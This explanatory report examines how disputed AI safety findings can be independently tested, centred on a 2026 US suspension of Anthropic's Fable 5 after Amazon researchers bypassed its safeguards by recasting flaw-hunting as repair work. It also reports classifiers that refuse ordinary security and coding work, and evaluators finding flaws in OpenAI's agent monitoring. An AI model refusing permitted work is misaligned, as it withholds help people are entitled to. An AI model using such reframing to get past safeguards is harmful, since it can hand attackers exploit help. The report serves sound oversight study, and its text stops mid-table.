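# Independent technical evaluation of disputed AI safety findings when governments and companies disagree

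## What a disputed safety finding is and what a neutral test needs

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing urgent security concerns, barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two AI models made by Anthropic. Anthropic shut both models off worldwide and called the order a "misunderstanding" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

A disputed finding is a technical claim about a risk on which a government and a company, or two governments, give conflicting accounts. Similar disputes before AI concerned a cipher, telephone network equipment, cars and a nerve agent. They are hard to settle because part of the evidence is usually secret or too dangerous to publish, so the public has to decide whom to believe. One way to settle them is to have a neutral evaluator test the claim. This is a person or body that answers to neither side and has no stake in the result, though few real evaluators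 fit that description exactly.

A disputed claim about an AI model often concerns its safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. It is universal if it works across many harmful tasks and narrow if it works for one or a few, and which kind a government has found can matter a great deal. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak as a single attack pattern that works across many prompts or tasks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes it as a method that "can very broadly bypass" the safeguards. The boundary between universal and narrow is imprecise, since neither company gives a number of tasks at which a jailbreak becomes universal.

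Two government bodies do much of the testing. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a small unit of the US Commerce Department that tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, often on models whose developers had weakened or removed the safeguards for the purpose. By November the government had renamed it CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, does similar work with about eight times the budget. METR, a US nonprofit, evaluates the abilities and behaviour of advanced models. A sponsor can also convene a one-off expert panel, which answers a single question and dissolves once it has reported. Such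 a panel has no long relationship with a company to protect, but it has no equipment of its own and sees only what its sponsor can get for it.

### Four questions in one dispute

Disputes over safety findings tend to mix four questions: whether the reported behaviour reproduces, whether it gives users a capability gain (something they could not do with tools already available), how much harm could follow, and what response is justified. Anthropic's objection to the June order covered all four within a page. The company had reviewed a demonstration of the bypass, said other public models found the same software flaws without a bypass, knew of no harmful result, and thought a recall disproportionate. A reader can accept the first of these points without accepting the last.

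Evaluators can answer the first question if they have the right version of the system, the method and enough time. A failed attempt proves less than a successful one, because evaluators who stop early may miss a working attack. In 2025 a CAISI team found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and at first judged them useless to an attacker. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team then found a way around the product's protections and built a complete attack that worked about half the time.

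Testing for capability gain requires comparing the model's results with a baseline, which is the same task attempted with the same effort using what anyone can already get. OpenAI's playbook separates claims about whether a model can do a task at all, how well its safeguards hold, and how models compare under equal conditions. Reproducing a jailbreak is evidence about safeguards, while capability gain is a comparative claim, and a test designed for one does not establish the other. A government and a company can therefore both cite sound results and still contradict each other.

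How much harm an AI model could cause depends partly on conditions outside the laboratory, including how many people have access, what some of them want, what else they would need, and how fast defenders can patch. Evaluators can measure some relevant factors, such as the cost of an attack. OpenAI points out that an attack with a low success rate still matters if the attacker can afford to keep trying. But in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, called it "very difficult" to conclude much from test results about settings that weren't tested. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that a finding should hold only for the version, users, controls and setting that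 the evaluator examined, and that evaluators should revisit it when the developer deploys an update. Under this rule, neither side in a dispute could use a clean test of a March version to rebut a claim about an April version, or use a flaw in one configuration to condemn every product with the same name.

Test results alone cannot settle what response is justified. Two officials with identical results could disagree about a recall because they weigh the burden on customers, or a small chance of disaster, differently. Kalkar and colleagues argue that lawmakers should set the criteria and that verification bodies should not determine which risks warrant intervention, partly because doing so would expose those bodies to accusations of ideological capture. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call for audit reports to include recommendations, which is compatible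 with this position as long as someone other than the auditor makes the decision.

Evaluators still have more influence over the response than this division of labour suggests, because they choose the baseline. A lot counts as a gain when the baseline is a novice, but almost nothing does when it is a skilled professional with existing tools. It is therefore sensible to have both parties accept the baseline before anyone sees a result.

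### The evidence and who guards it

When a government and a company dispute a safety finding, neither usually has everything an evaluator needs. The government may have intelligence, or an attack that someone reported to it. The company has the system and the records of its use. Either can hinder the evaluation by withholding what it has.

| Evidence | Who wants it protected | Why |
|---|---|---|
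| Classified intelligence | The government that gathered it | Disclosure can expose the source or the means of collection |
| Attack methods | Usually both sides | Readers can use a working attack until someone fixes the flaw |
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | The developer, often its government too | A thief could run the model and strip out its safeguards |
| Source code | The developer | Rivals learn how the product works, and attackers learn where to look |
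| User data | Users, and the company that promised them privacy | Prompts and files can identify people and contain their own secrets |
| Trade secrets, such as training methods | The developer and its investors | Their value lies in rivals not knowing them |

Brundage and colleagues accept that many of these details are legitimately confidential. They treat that as the reason for auditing, because someone the public has grounds to trust must read the evidence that the public cannot. But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI feared in October 2026 that evaluators working on their premises would take proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

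A trade secret can also be evidence of risk. METR has had employee-level access at Anthropic since October 2026, but that access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A tester can find out whether a jailbreak works without knowing the architecture, but may find it harder to explain why it works or predict whether a repair will last.

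Developers and governments may also have less respectable reasons for secrecy. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, note that developers may worry about assessors uncovering improprieties that bring legal or reputational trouble. An agency that acted on thin evidence has a similar reason to keep it classified. Outsiders can't distinguish this kind of secrecy from the legitimate kind, so someone independent has to see the material or, with some newer techniques, test it without seeing it. Evaluators in turn have to show that they can keep the material confidential. METR (2026) sorts what developers and governments give it into six confidentiality levels, the strictest of which restricts information even within METR.

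### What independence consists of

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation by the evaluators' freedom to use their own judgement and report what they find without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their resources. Evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to sustain the work over time. In the twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI institutes that the paper studied, control over a test's design without control over the computing power, data, funding and model access behind it never produced more than partial independence. An evaluator's having written its own test plan is therefore not enough to establish that it is independent.

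When a government is a party to the dispute, its influence over the evaluator matters as much as the developer's, though most of this literature focuses on developers.

Companies and governments can both influence who evaluates a disputed finding. Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own reviewers, and when OpenAI took on four outside assessors in November 2026, it could in many cases approve each member of the team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A party that picks its examiner can keep looking until it finds a lenient one, and Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent that. Governments have a less visible form of the same power when the evidence is classified. A cleared reviewer is an outsider whom a government has approved to see classified material, and the government can refuse that approval.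 Vetting is a reasonable precaution against leaks, but it gives a government that is party to the dispute a veto over who examines its claim.

Evaluators are seldom financially independent of the companies they evaluate either. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it unreleased models and free computing, and it has disclosed that this gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with them. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, is to evaluate Anthropic from the inside, while Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its tools. Disclosure lets readers take such incentives into account but does not remove them.

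Public funding does not guarantee neutrality. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISSI is the industry's "primary point of contact" in government and is also tasked with opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argued that its security tests may be rigorous without being independent of industry. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI had a budget of $10 million a year, had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In a dispute between Washington and an American developer, CAISSI has ties to both sides. UK AISI is further removed from such a dispute, but developers' goodwill still matters, since OpenAI,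 for example, works with it under a voluntary agreement.

The scope of an evaluation, meaning the questions the evaluator may examine, is fixed before the work starts. It can make a report misleading even when nobody falsifies anything, because a government or company can easily cite accurate findings on an undisputed question as if they settled the dispute. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's November assessment would be less expansive than METR had proposed. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to adjust the scope when they find something unexpected.

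Access includes time and people as well as machines. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release but got four, and narrowed its assessment to fit. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, at least 20 are often necessary. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that when OpenAI employees who are not on an approved list contact Apollo Research, another of the four assessors, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such arrangements and that assessors may ask to speak to others. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that limited access, information and time can reduce the rigour of an evaluation. Failing to find a jailbreak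 in four days is weak evidence that none exists, but a short test does not make a jailbreak that was reproduced any less real.

The last issue is who controls the report's text. A redaction right lets the owner of the evidence remove passages from an evaluator's report. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", but people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control on 5 October. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. Anthropic has since set up three tiers for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier need approval to publish, while those in the upper two do not and may publicly challenge redactions.

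Apollo's terms at OpenAI, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI request the removal even of evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. This right is probably the most valuable term in the agreement, since without it readers cannot tell a trivial cut from one that undermines a conclusion. Delay is also a risk, because even a complete report may no longer matter if it arrives months after a ban has taken effect.

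### Disclosure routes and what outsiders can check

Openly publishing the method, data and results helps outsiders most, because anyone with the skill and access to the system can repeat the work. But sensitive evidence rules out this option more often than any other. Published documents can also lack the detail needed to check them. The "system cards" that developers issue with new models, for example, often report evaluation results with little detail on how testers reached them.

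When a report is redacted, outsiders can still follow the reasoning that remains, and a reviewer who has read the full text can tell them how much the redactions matter. In March, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 and discussed the redactions in a public review. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but the claim is specific enough that someone with access could later contradict it.

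Controlled disclosure means giving sensitive evidence to named people under set conditions before, or instead of, publication. Evaluators often do this by publishing a summary of their conclusions and restricting access to the full report. METR and Redwood Research did so after testing OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents in July and August 2026. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI got 61 pages, the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches. Outsiders can check who did such a review, when, and under what stated limits, but not whether the summary is milder than the full report. Brundage and colleagues propose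 sending full reports to company boards and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. If only one side in a dispute with a government has the full report, the two sides may also disagree about what it contains.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe options that disclose even less, such as stating only that a review took place or publishing nothing at all. They recommend detailed public reports at least quarterly, with narrow redaction rights, and would eventually have evaluators take serious unresolved concerns to a government body. That last step works when the government is not part of the dispute, but if the government made the disputed claim, the evaluator would be appealing to one of the parties.

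In a classified briefing, officials present the evidence to people with clearance and publish little or nothing. CAISI's agreements with developers allow for testing in classified environments, so an AI finding can be both produced and presented in secret. Outsiders may learn that a briefing happened and who attended, and can compare what the attendees say afterwards, but they cannot examine the evidence or find out which questions the testers did not investigate. It helps somewhat if a cleared reviewer from outside government attends and is free to say publicly whether the evidence supports the claim, but outsiders must still rely on that reviewer's judgement and on the government having shown the reviewer everything relevant.

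## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two products built on the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which vetted organisations use its strongest hacking models to find and patch flaws in their own software. Fable 5 went on general sale with much heavier safeguards. The most important were classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a conversation as it happens and block anything that looks like harmful hacking. The safety of the general release depended heavily on these classifiers, because Anthropic had repeatedly said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for the general public.

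Before the release, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards. Anthropic reported that none had found a universal jailbreak. It also said at launch that every developer's safeguards were vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks.

Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already poor. Earlier in the year, the administration had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a second dispute, over who could use Mythos. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The company named in news reports denied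 having such ties. The paper also cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

### Amazon's report and the order of 12 June

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Within two days of Fable 5's release, Amazon researchers got past its safeguards by presenting a search for security flaws as ordinary repair work. Amazon told Anthropic, and then on Thursday 11 June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models.

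It is unclear why Amazon was testing Fable 5. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, the "trusted partner" that officials later described was working partly at their request. Amazon competes with Anthropic in AI but also had a large financial stake in the company, so it is hard to see what it would have gained by exaggerating its warning.

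Amazon may not have been the only source. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, at least five other companies called senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning. Axios did not name them or describe what they had found. Anthropic believed the government had received one potential jailbreak.

On Friday 12 June, officials demanded that Anthropic take both models down. It did not, and at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls. President Trump had approved the decision, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline for everyone, three days after Fable 5 went on sale.

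### How a rule about foreign nationals took the model away from everyone

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence to export something. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the government had never before extended export controls to AI models or access to them.

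US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The order therefore applied to a French engineer living in Texas as well as a customer in Paris, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not apply to US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

Anthropic could in principle have gone on serving those people. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But the order took effect immediately, Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, and Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches. Serving any foreign user it failed to identify could have been a breach, so the company switched the models off for all customers, which the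 government had asked for by telephone that afternoon but had not formally ordered.

The order's legality is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a deemed export requires the "release" of a technology, but Fable users only send prompts and receive answers, and never see the weights or source code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could reply that access amounts to release because a foreign company can use a model's answers to train a copy. A customer, Legion Legaltech, sued over the order on 23 June.

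The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, gave a ground other than a jailbreak. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. He did not say how they would use them, and he applied the order to every country, although one of the rules he cited covers only a short list. Officials made their claims about the jailbreak by telephone, on social media and anonymously to reporters, so an evaluator asked to test the government's finding would have had trouble discovering exactly what it was.

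### The official and company accounts

The two sides disagree about what happened in the hours before the letter. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Others told Politico that the controls were a last resort, and that Bessent had warned Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision.

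People close to Anthropic describe a much shorter sequence of events. They say the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. They also say that there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. In the calls that followed, Amodei and his colleagues argued that the bypass was simple, that people could do the same with other models, and that it revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems.

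Nearly all of this comes from unnamed people with a stake in the dispute. Call records would show whether the talks began in the early morning or at 1 p.m., but neither side has released any.

The fullest official account from a named source is a post on X on 13 June by David Sacks, co-chair of the President's council of science advisers and previously the administration's AI adviser. The account is second-hand. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware) quotes Sacks introducing it as what he believed to be true after conversations with people inside and outside government. Two other reports add to the official case. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) collected officials' complaints about the company's conduct, and *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a second motive for the order.

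| Point in dispute | Administration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to release | The company failed to "honor" a recent executive order on AI and cybersecurity, officials told Axios | The government explicitly approved the release |
| What the bypass gave | A way through the guardrails between Fable 5 and the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos, and so a serious matter, according to Sacks | A few minor, already known flaws that other public models can find with no bypass |
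| What the government showed the company | A trusted partner of both sides had come forward with the jailbreak, according to Sacks | Only verbal evidence of one narrow, non-universal bypass |
| Response to the request | Amodei refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, according to Sacks | The company never refused to fix anything, a source close to it told Fox Business |
| Chinese access | Suspicion that a China-linked group had reached Mythos was part of the reason, a source told Albergotti | Officials did not raise the subject in the talks about Fable 5 |
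| The Pentagon quarrel | Unrelated, according to Sacks | The company called the order a misunderstanding |

The accounts of whether Anthropic refused are closer than they look. Anthropic did not withdraw Fable 5 when asked, and it told officials that the finding was not serious. It denies only that it refused to fix the bypass. An official could fairly have taken Anthropic's view of the finding as a refusal, but Anthropic could fairly answer that nobody had told it what to fix.

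That answer is weaker than it sounds, because Amazon had already told Anthropic about the finding. By the evening of the order, Anthropic had reviewed a written report that it believed was the basis of the government's action, and it appears to have sent the report to an outside expert before anyone expected export controls. "Only verbal evidence" describes what the government had handed over. Anthropic knew a good deal more than that, but it did not know whether the government had anything else.

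Accounts also differ on whether the government gave permission. Anthropic told one Axios reporter that it had "explicit approval", but a source close to the company told another that Anthropic had notified the government several times and that the government "did not object". Neither side has published a document that would show which happened.

The two sides were partly talking about different things when they discussed how serious the finding was. Anthropic was describing what Amazon's researchers had got out of the model, while Sacks was describing what someone might get out of it if the guardrails failed. His concern was reasonable, and Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos had done much to create it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, made the general argument in *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* that if people could easily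 jailbreak the safeguards, Fable 5 could pose risks that would prompt intervention in any other technology. Officials may have had in mind a reported test of Mythos at the NSA. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours*, Senator Mark Warner said on 11 June that the head of the NSA had told him Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an authorised exercise. No agency has confirmed this. Even if the account is accurate, it is evidence about Mythos, and the dispute was over whether Amazon's technique gave Fable 5 users the same abilities.

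### Moussouris's reading of the report

Katie Moussouris came closer than any other outsider to reviewing the finding. She runs Luta Security, a firm that helps organisations handle reports of software flaws. Anthropic gave her Amazon's report and asked for her opinion. Her description of the report in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* is still the most detailed public one.

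By Moussouris's account, the researchers gave Fable 5 and Mythos, and also Opus, an older and less capable line of Anthropic models, open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. After getting past the initial refusal, they used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the patches. Moussouris concluded that this was not a guardrail bypass. She argued that defenders find, fix and test flaws every day, and that stopping a model from helping with this work would make it worse at defence.

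Moussouris is well qualified. She created the Pentagon's first bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to report flaws, and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In public, the administration responded by calling her a "radical Democrat" and did not address what she said about the report.

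Still, Anthropic, a party to the dispute, chose her and gave her the paper, and she did not repeat the experiment. She could describe what Amazon's researchers had written but could not know whether the government had relied on anything else. She also held a firm view on the policy. These limits do not make her description wrong, and Amazon has not contradicted it, but a neutral evaluator would have needed more than a copy of the paper from Anthropic.

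Her account also leaves the most sensitive point unclear, which is whether Fable 5 wrote exploits. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, people familiar with Amazon's concerns said they centred on the model writing "proofs of concept", short programs that show a flaw is real by exploiting it. Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentioned only that the model had identified flaws, but on 30 June the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged that in one case it had also produced code showing how to exploit one. Moussouris's "scripts that test the patches" may well be proofs of concept under a friendlier name, since one way to check a patch is to try the attack and see whether it still works. The same script can help a defender confirm a repair or give an attacker a starting point against anyone who hasn't installed the patch.

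### Anthropic's reruns on other models

Anthropic tested other models on the tasks from Amazon's report to check whether Fable 5 had capabilities they lacked, and published the results on 30 June. Many less capable models could find the same flaws, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model.

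This is the most useful technical evidence from either side, and it came from the company with the most to lose. Anthropic did not publish the prompts, the number of attempts or how much human help each model received. The claim is still specific enough for others to contradict. Amazon, which has the original material and access to several of these models, has not publicly disputed the result. Any competent laboratory with the test material could repeat the Kimi part of the comparison.

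If the reruns are correct, they show that nothing in Amazon's demonstration required a Mythos-class model, which is a good answer to anyone who cited the demonstration itself as proof of danger. But a task that even Haiku 4.5 can complete cannot distinguish a strong model from a weak one, so it cannot show whether the technique would also have worked on a task that only Mythos can do, which was what worried Sacks. To find out, someone would have had to try the technique on harder targets, with Mythos 5 and the weaker models as comparisons.

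Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. It calls this extra zone of blocked requests a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic argues that Amazon's technique got into this margin but no further, so the classifiers would still have stopped a request to build a real attack. This is plausible and fits users' complaints that Fable 5 refused ordinary security work, but no public description of Amazon's report includes such a request.

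### Government testing

According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is the only public account of the result, and CAISI does not appear to have published a statement. Anthropic gave no figures, did not describe the tests and did not say whether CAISI had tried Amazon's technique on the old safeguards.

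CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so one might expect any bias in this dispute to favour the order. Its researchers instead seem to have praised the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly justified that order. The two positions are compatible, because a safeguard can be extraordinarily strong in general and still have one hole in it. But Anthropic's paraphrase alone doesn't show whether CAISI thought the hole mattered.

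The NSA may also have checked Amazon's findings earlier. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the White House asked the agency to examine them, and that it concluded users could remove the guardrails. This account is second-hand, and the NSA has published nothing to support it. If the examination began after Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday, the agency had less than a day before the ultimatum, which is enough time to reproduce a simple technique but not to establish how broadly it works. The NSA was also hardly neutral if it had been lobbying for export controls on Anthropic before the release.

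### The open letter

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. It appeared on 14 June with more than 80 signatures and had nearly 150 within days. When SC Media counted 126 signatories, they included at least 26 current or former heads of corporate security and 21 chief executives. The signatories argued that Amazon's technique allowed only secure code review, that GPT-5.5, Opus, Sonnet and Kimi could do the same, and that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

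Most of the signers had not read Amazon's report. Moussouris, who signed, said so and added that her colleagues were confident the controls were a mistake "whatever the paper says". Stamos may be an exception. TechSpot reports that he said he had reviewed the research, although Moussouris thought she was the only outside expert who had read the paper.

The letter deserves weight on whether a recall would hurt defenders and on what GPT-5.5 can do, because an expert can have a useful opinion on those subjects without reading the report. It is almost worthless as evidence of what Amazon found, no matter how many people signed it. Some signers also worked for companies with an interest in the outcome, such as Google and Nvidia, which both belonged to Project Glasswing.

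Another problem with the claim that Mythos-class models are not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws is that Anthropic says Mythos 5 does this more effectively than any other model. The company defended Fable 5 by saying that its safeguards prevented users from accessing those abilities. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who also opposed the order, complained that some signers were playing down abilities they had previously described as a threat.

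### How the controls came off

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by 14 June and met Commerce officials the next day. Officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts think no developer can currently provide. By 16 June the talks were at an impasse. On 18 June Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint framework for judging when a jailbreak poses a serious danger.

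The government made its first concession on Friday 26 June, for Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide the model to its own foreign employees and to a list of named organisations, which included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. He wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks" and found appropriate safeguards in place, and he reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes some sense if the government's main worry was who had access, because it could vet a hundred organisations but not the general public.

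Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported the next day that other agencies had judged Fable 5 safe to return, but the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet agreed. The story did not say what any of them had tested. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide.

Anthropic had changed the product in the meantime. It worked with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information, but too little detail to help an attacker. It gave no blocking rate for variants of the technique, such as reworded attempts.

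The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and then passes them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not say how much more often, so outsiders cannot judge whether the change was worthwhile. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to remove the behaviour would make the model worse for defenders, and Anthropic's own description supports her on this point. According to Anthropic, the blocked behaviour had only ever helped with routine defensive work.

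Anthropic also promised to give designated government partners earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreak severity. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. He did not withdraw the original claim, and Anthropic did not concede it.

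Neither Amazon's report nor any government assessment of it seems to have become public in the weeks after the controls were lifted. Amazon consistently said that it does not share details of its discussions with governments. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, would not confirm that Jassy had raised concerns, and said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department, CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

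In his answer, Kessler pointed to CAISI as the department's source of technical judgement, but the only CAISI judgement anyone has reported is the favourable one in Anthropic's announcement. CAISI may have reached a different view before 12 June, or it may not have examined the bypass until the models were offline. Nobody has published a test of Amazon's technique on a task that separates Mythos from weaker models. Now that the new classifier is in place, an outsider could run such a test only if Anthropic restored the June version of the safeguards.

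## How to test whether a safeguard bypass adds capability

Anthropic's reruns, in which weaker models matched Amazon's examples, were a sensible first test for a capability gain. Amazon may have got the same result. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, reports that Amazon's tests found the behaviour in every leading model the company tried, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and its own.

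But the examples were too easy to show what Fable 5 would have done with harder material. A model's training data may have included the publicly catalogued flaws and their patches. The flaws that Amazon's researchers planted are likely to be of familiar types, since the researchers had to think of them. Two models that both succeed on easy examples may still differ widely in capability, and it would take a harder test to reveal the difference.

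The reruns also did not include Fable 5 without a bypass. Endor Labs, a software security company, gave it 200 vulnerability-fixing tasks and saw no safety refusals. Some of what Amazon's researchers obtained may therefore have been available without the bypass, so a proper test has to include the product as customers get it.

### Mowshowitz's proposed experiment

Some defenders of the order argued that a safeguard bypass was a problem even if Amazon's examples of it were trivial. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that this bypass had not released any dangerous capability, but proposed an experiment that could prove him wrong. Testers would choose valuable real software with an unpatched flaw that Mythos had found and exploited but that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone would attack the software using Fable 5 and the reported technique, without being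 told where the flaw was, while others tried with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. The testers would then compare the results.

Testing with unpublished flaws is much better than rerunning the original examples. A model can't draw on a published description of the flaw, and the attackers have to search for it, which is often a large part of the work.

A flaw can get onto the list of those that only Mythos can exploit by chance, because language models give different answers on different attempts. Suppose that Mythos and a weaker model each have an even chance of exploiting some flaw in a single attempt. One time in four, Mythos will succeed and the weaker model will fail, and the flaw will be added to the list. If evaluators then reuse the old failures as the weaker model's baseline, its baseline score is zero, and every success with the technique looks like a gain.

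Evaluators therefore have to rerun both the weaker models and Mythos, because some of Mythos's earlier successes were also lucky. The list will still favour flaws that suit Mythos, so the result would be a poor estimate of the gain across software in general. But it could answer the narrower question of whether the technique gives access to abilities that the safeguards were supposed to block, which is what worried Sacks.

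### A worked design

The following example and its results are invented. A neutral party holds sixty undisclosed flaws in real software. The software's maintainers know about the flaws and will publish patches when the test ends. Human researchers found half of the flaws, and the unrestricted model found the rest. Nobody chose a flaw because a weaker model had failed on it. The neutral party also has to keep the flaws from leaking to the companies whose models are being tested. Hidden test sets and secure hardware can help with this.

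| Arm of the test | Why evaluators need it |
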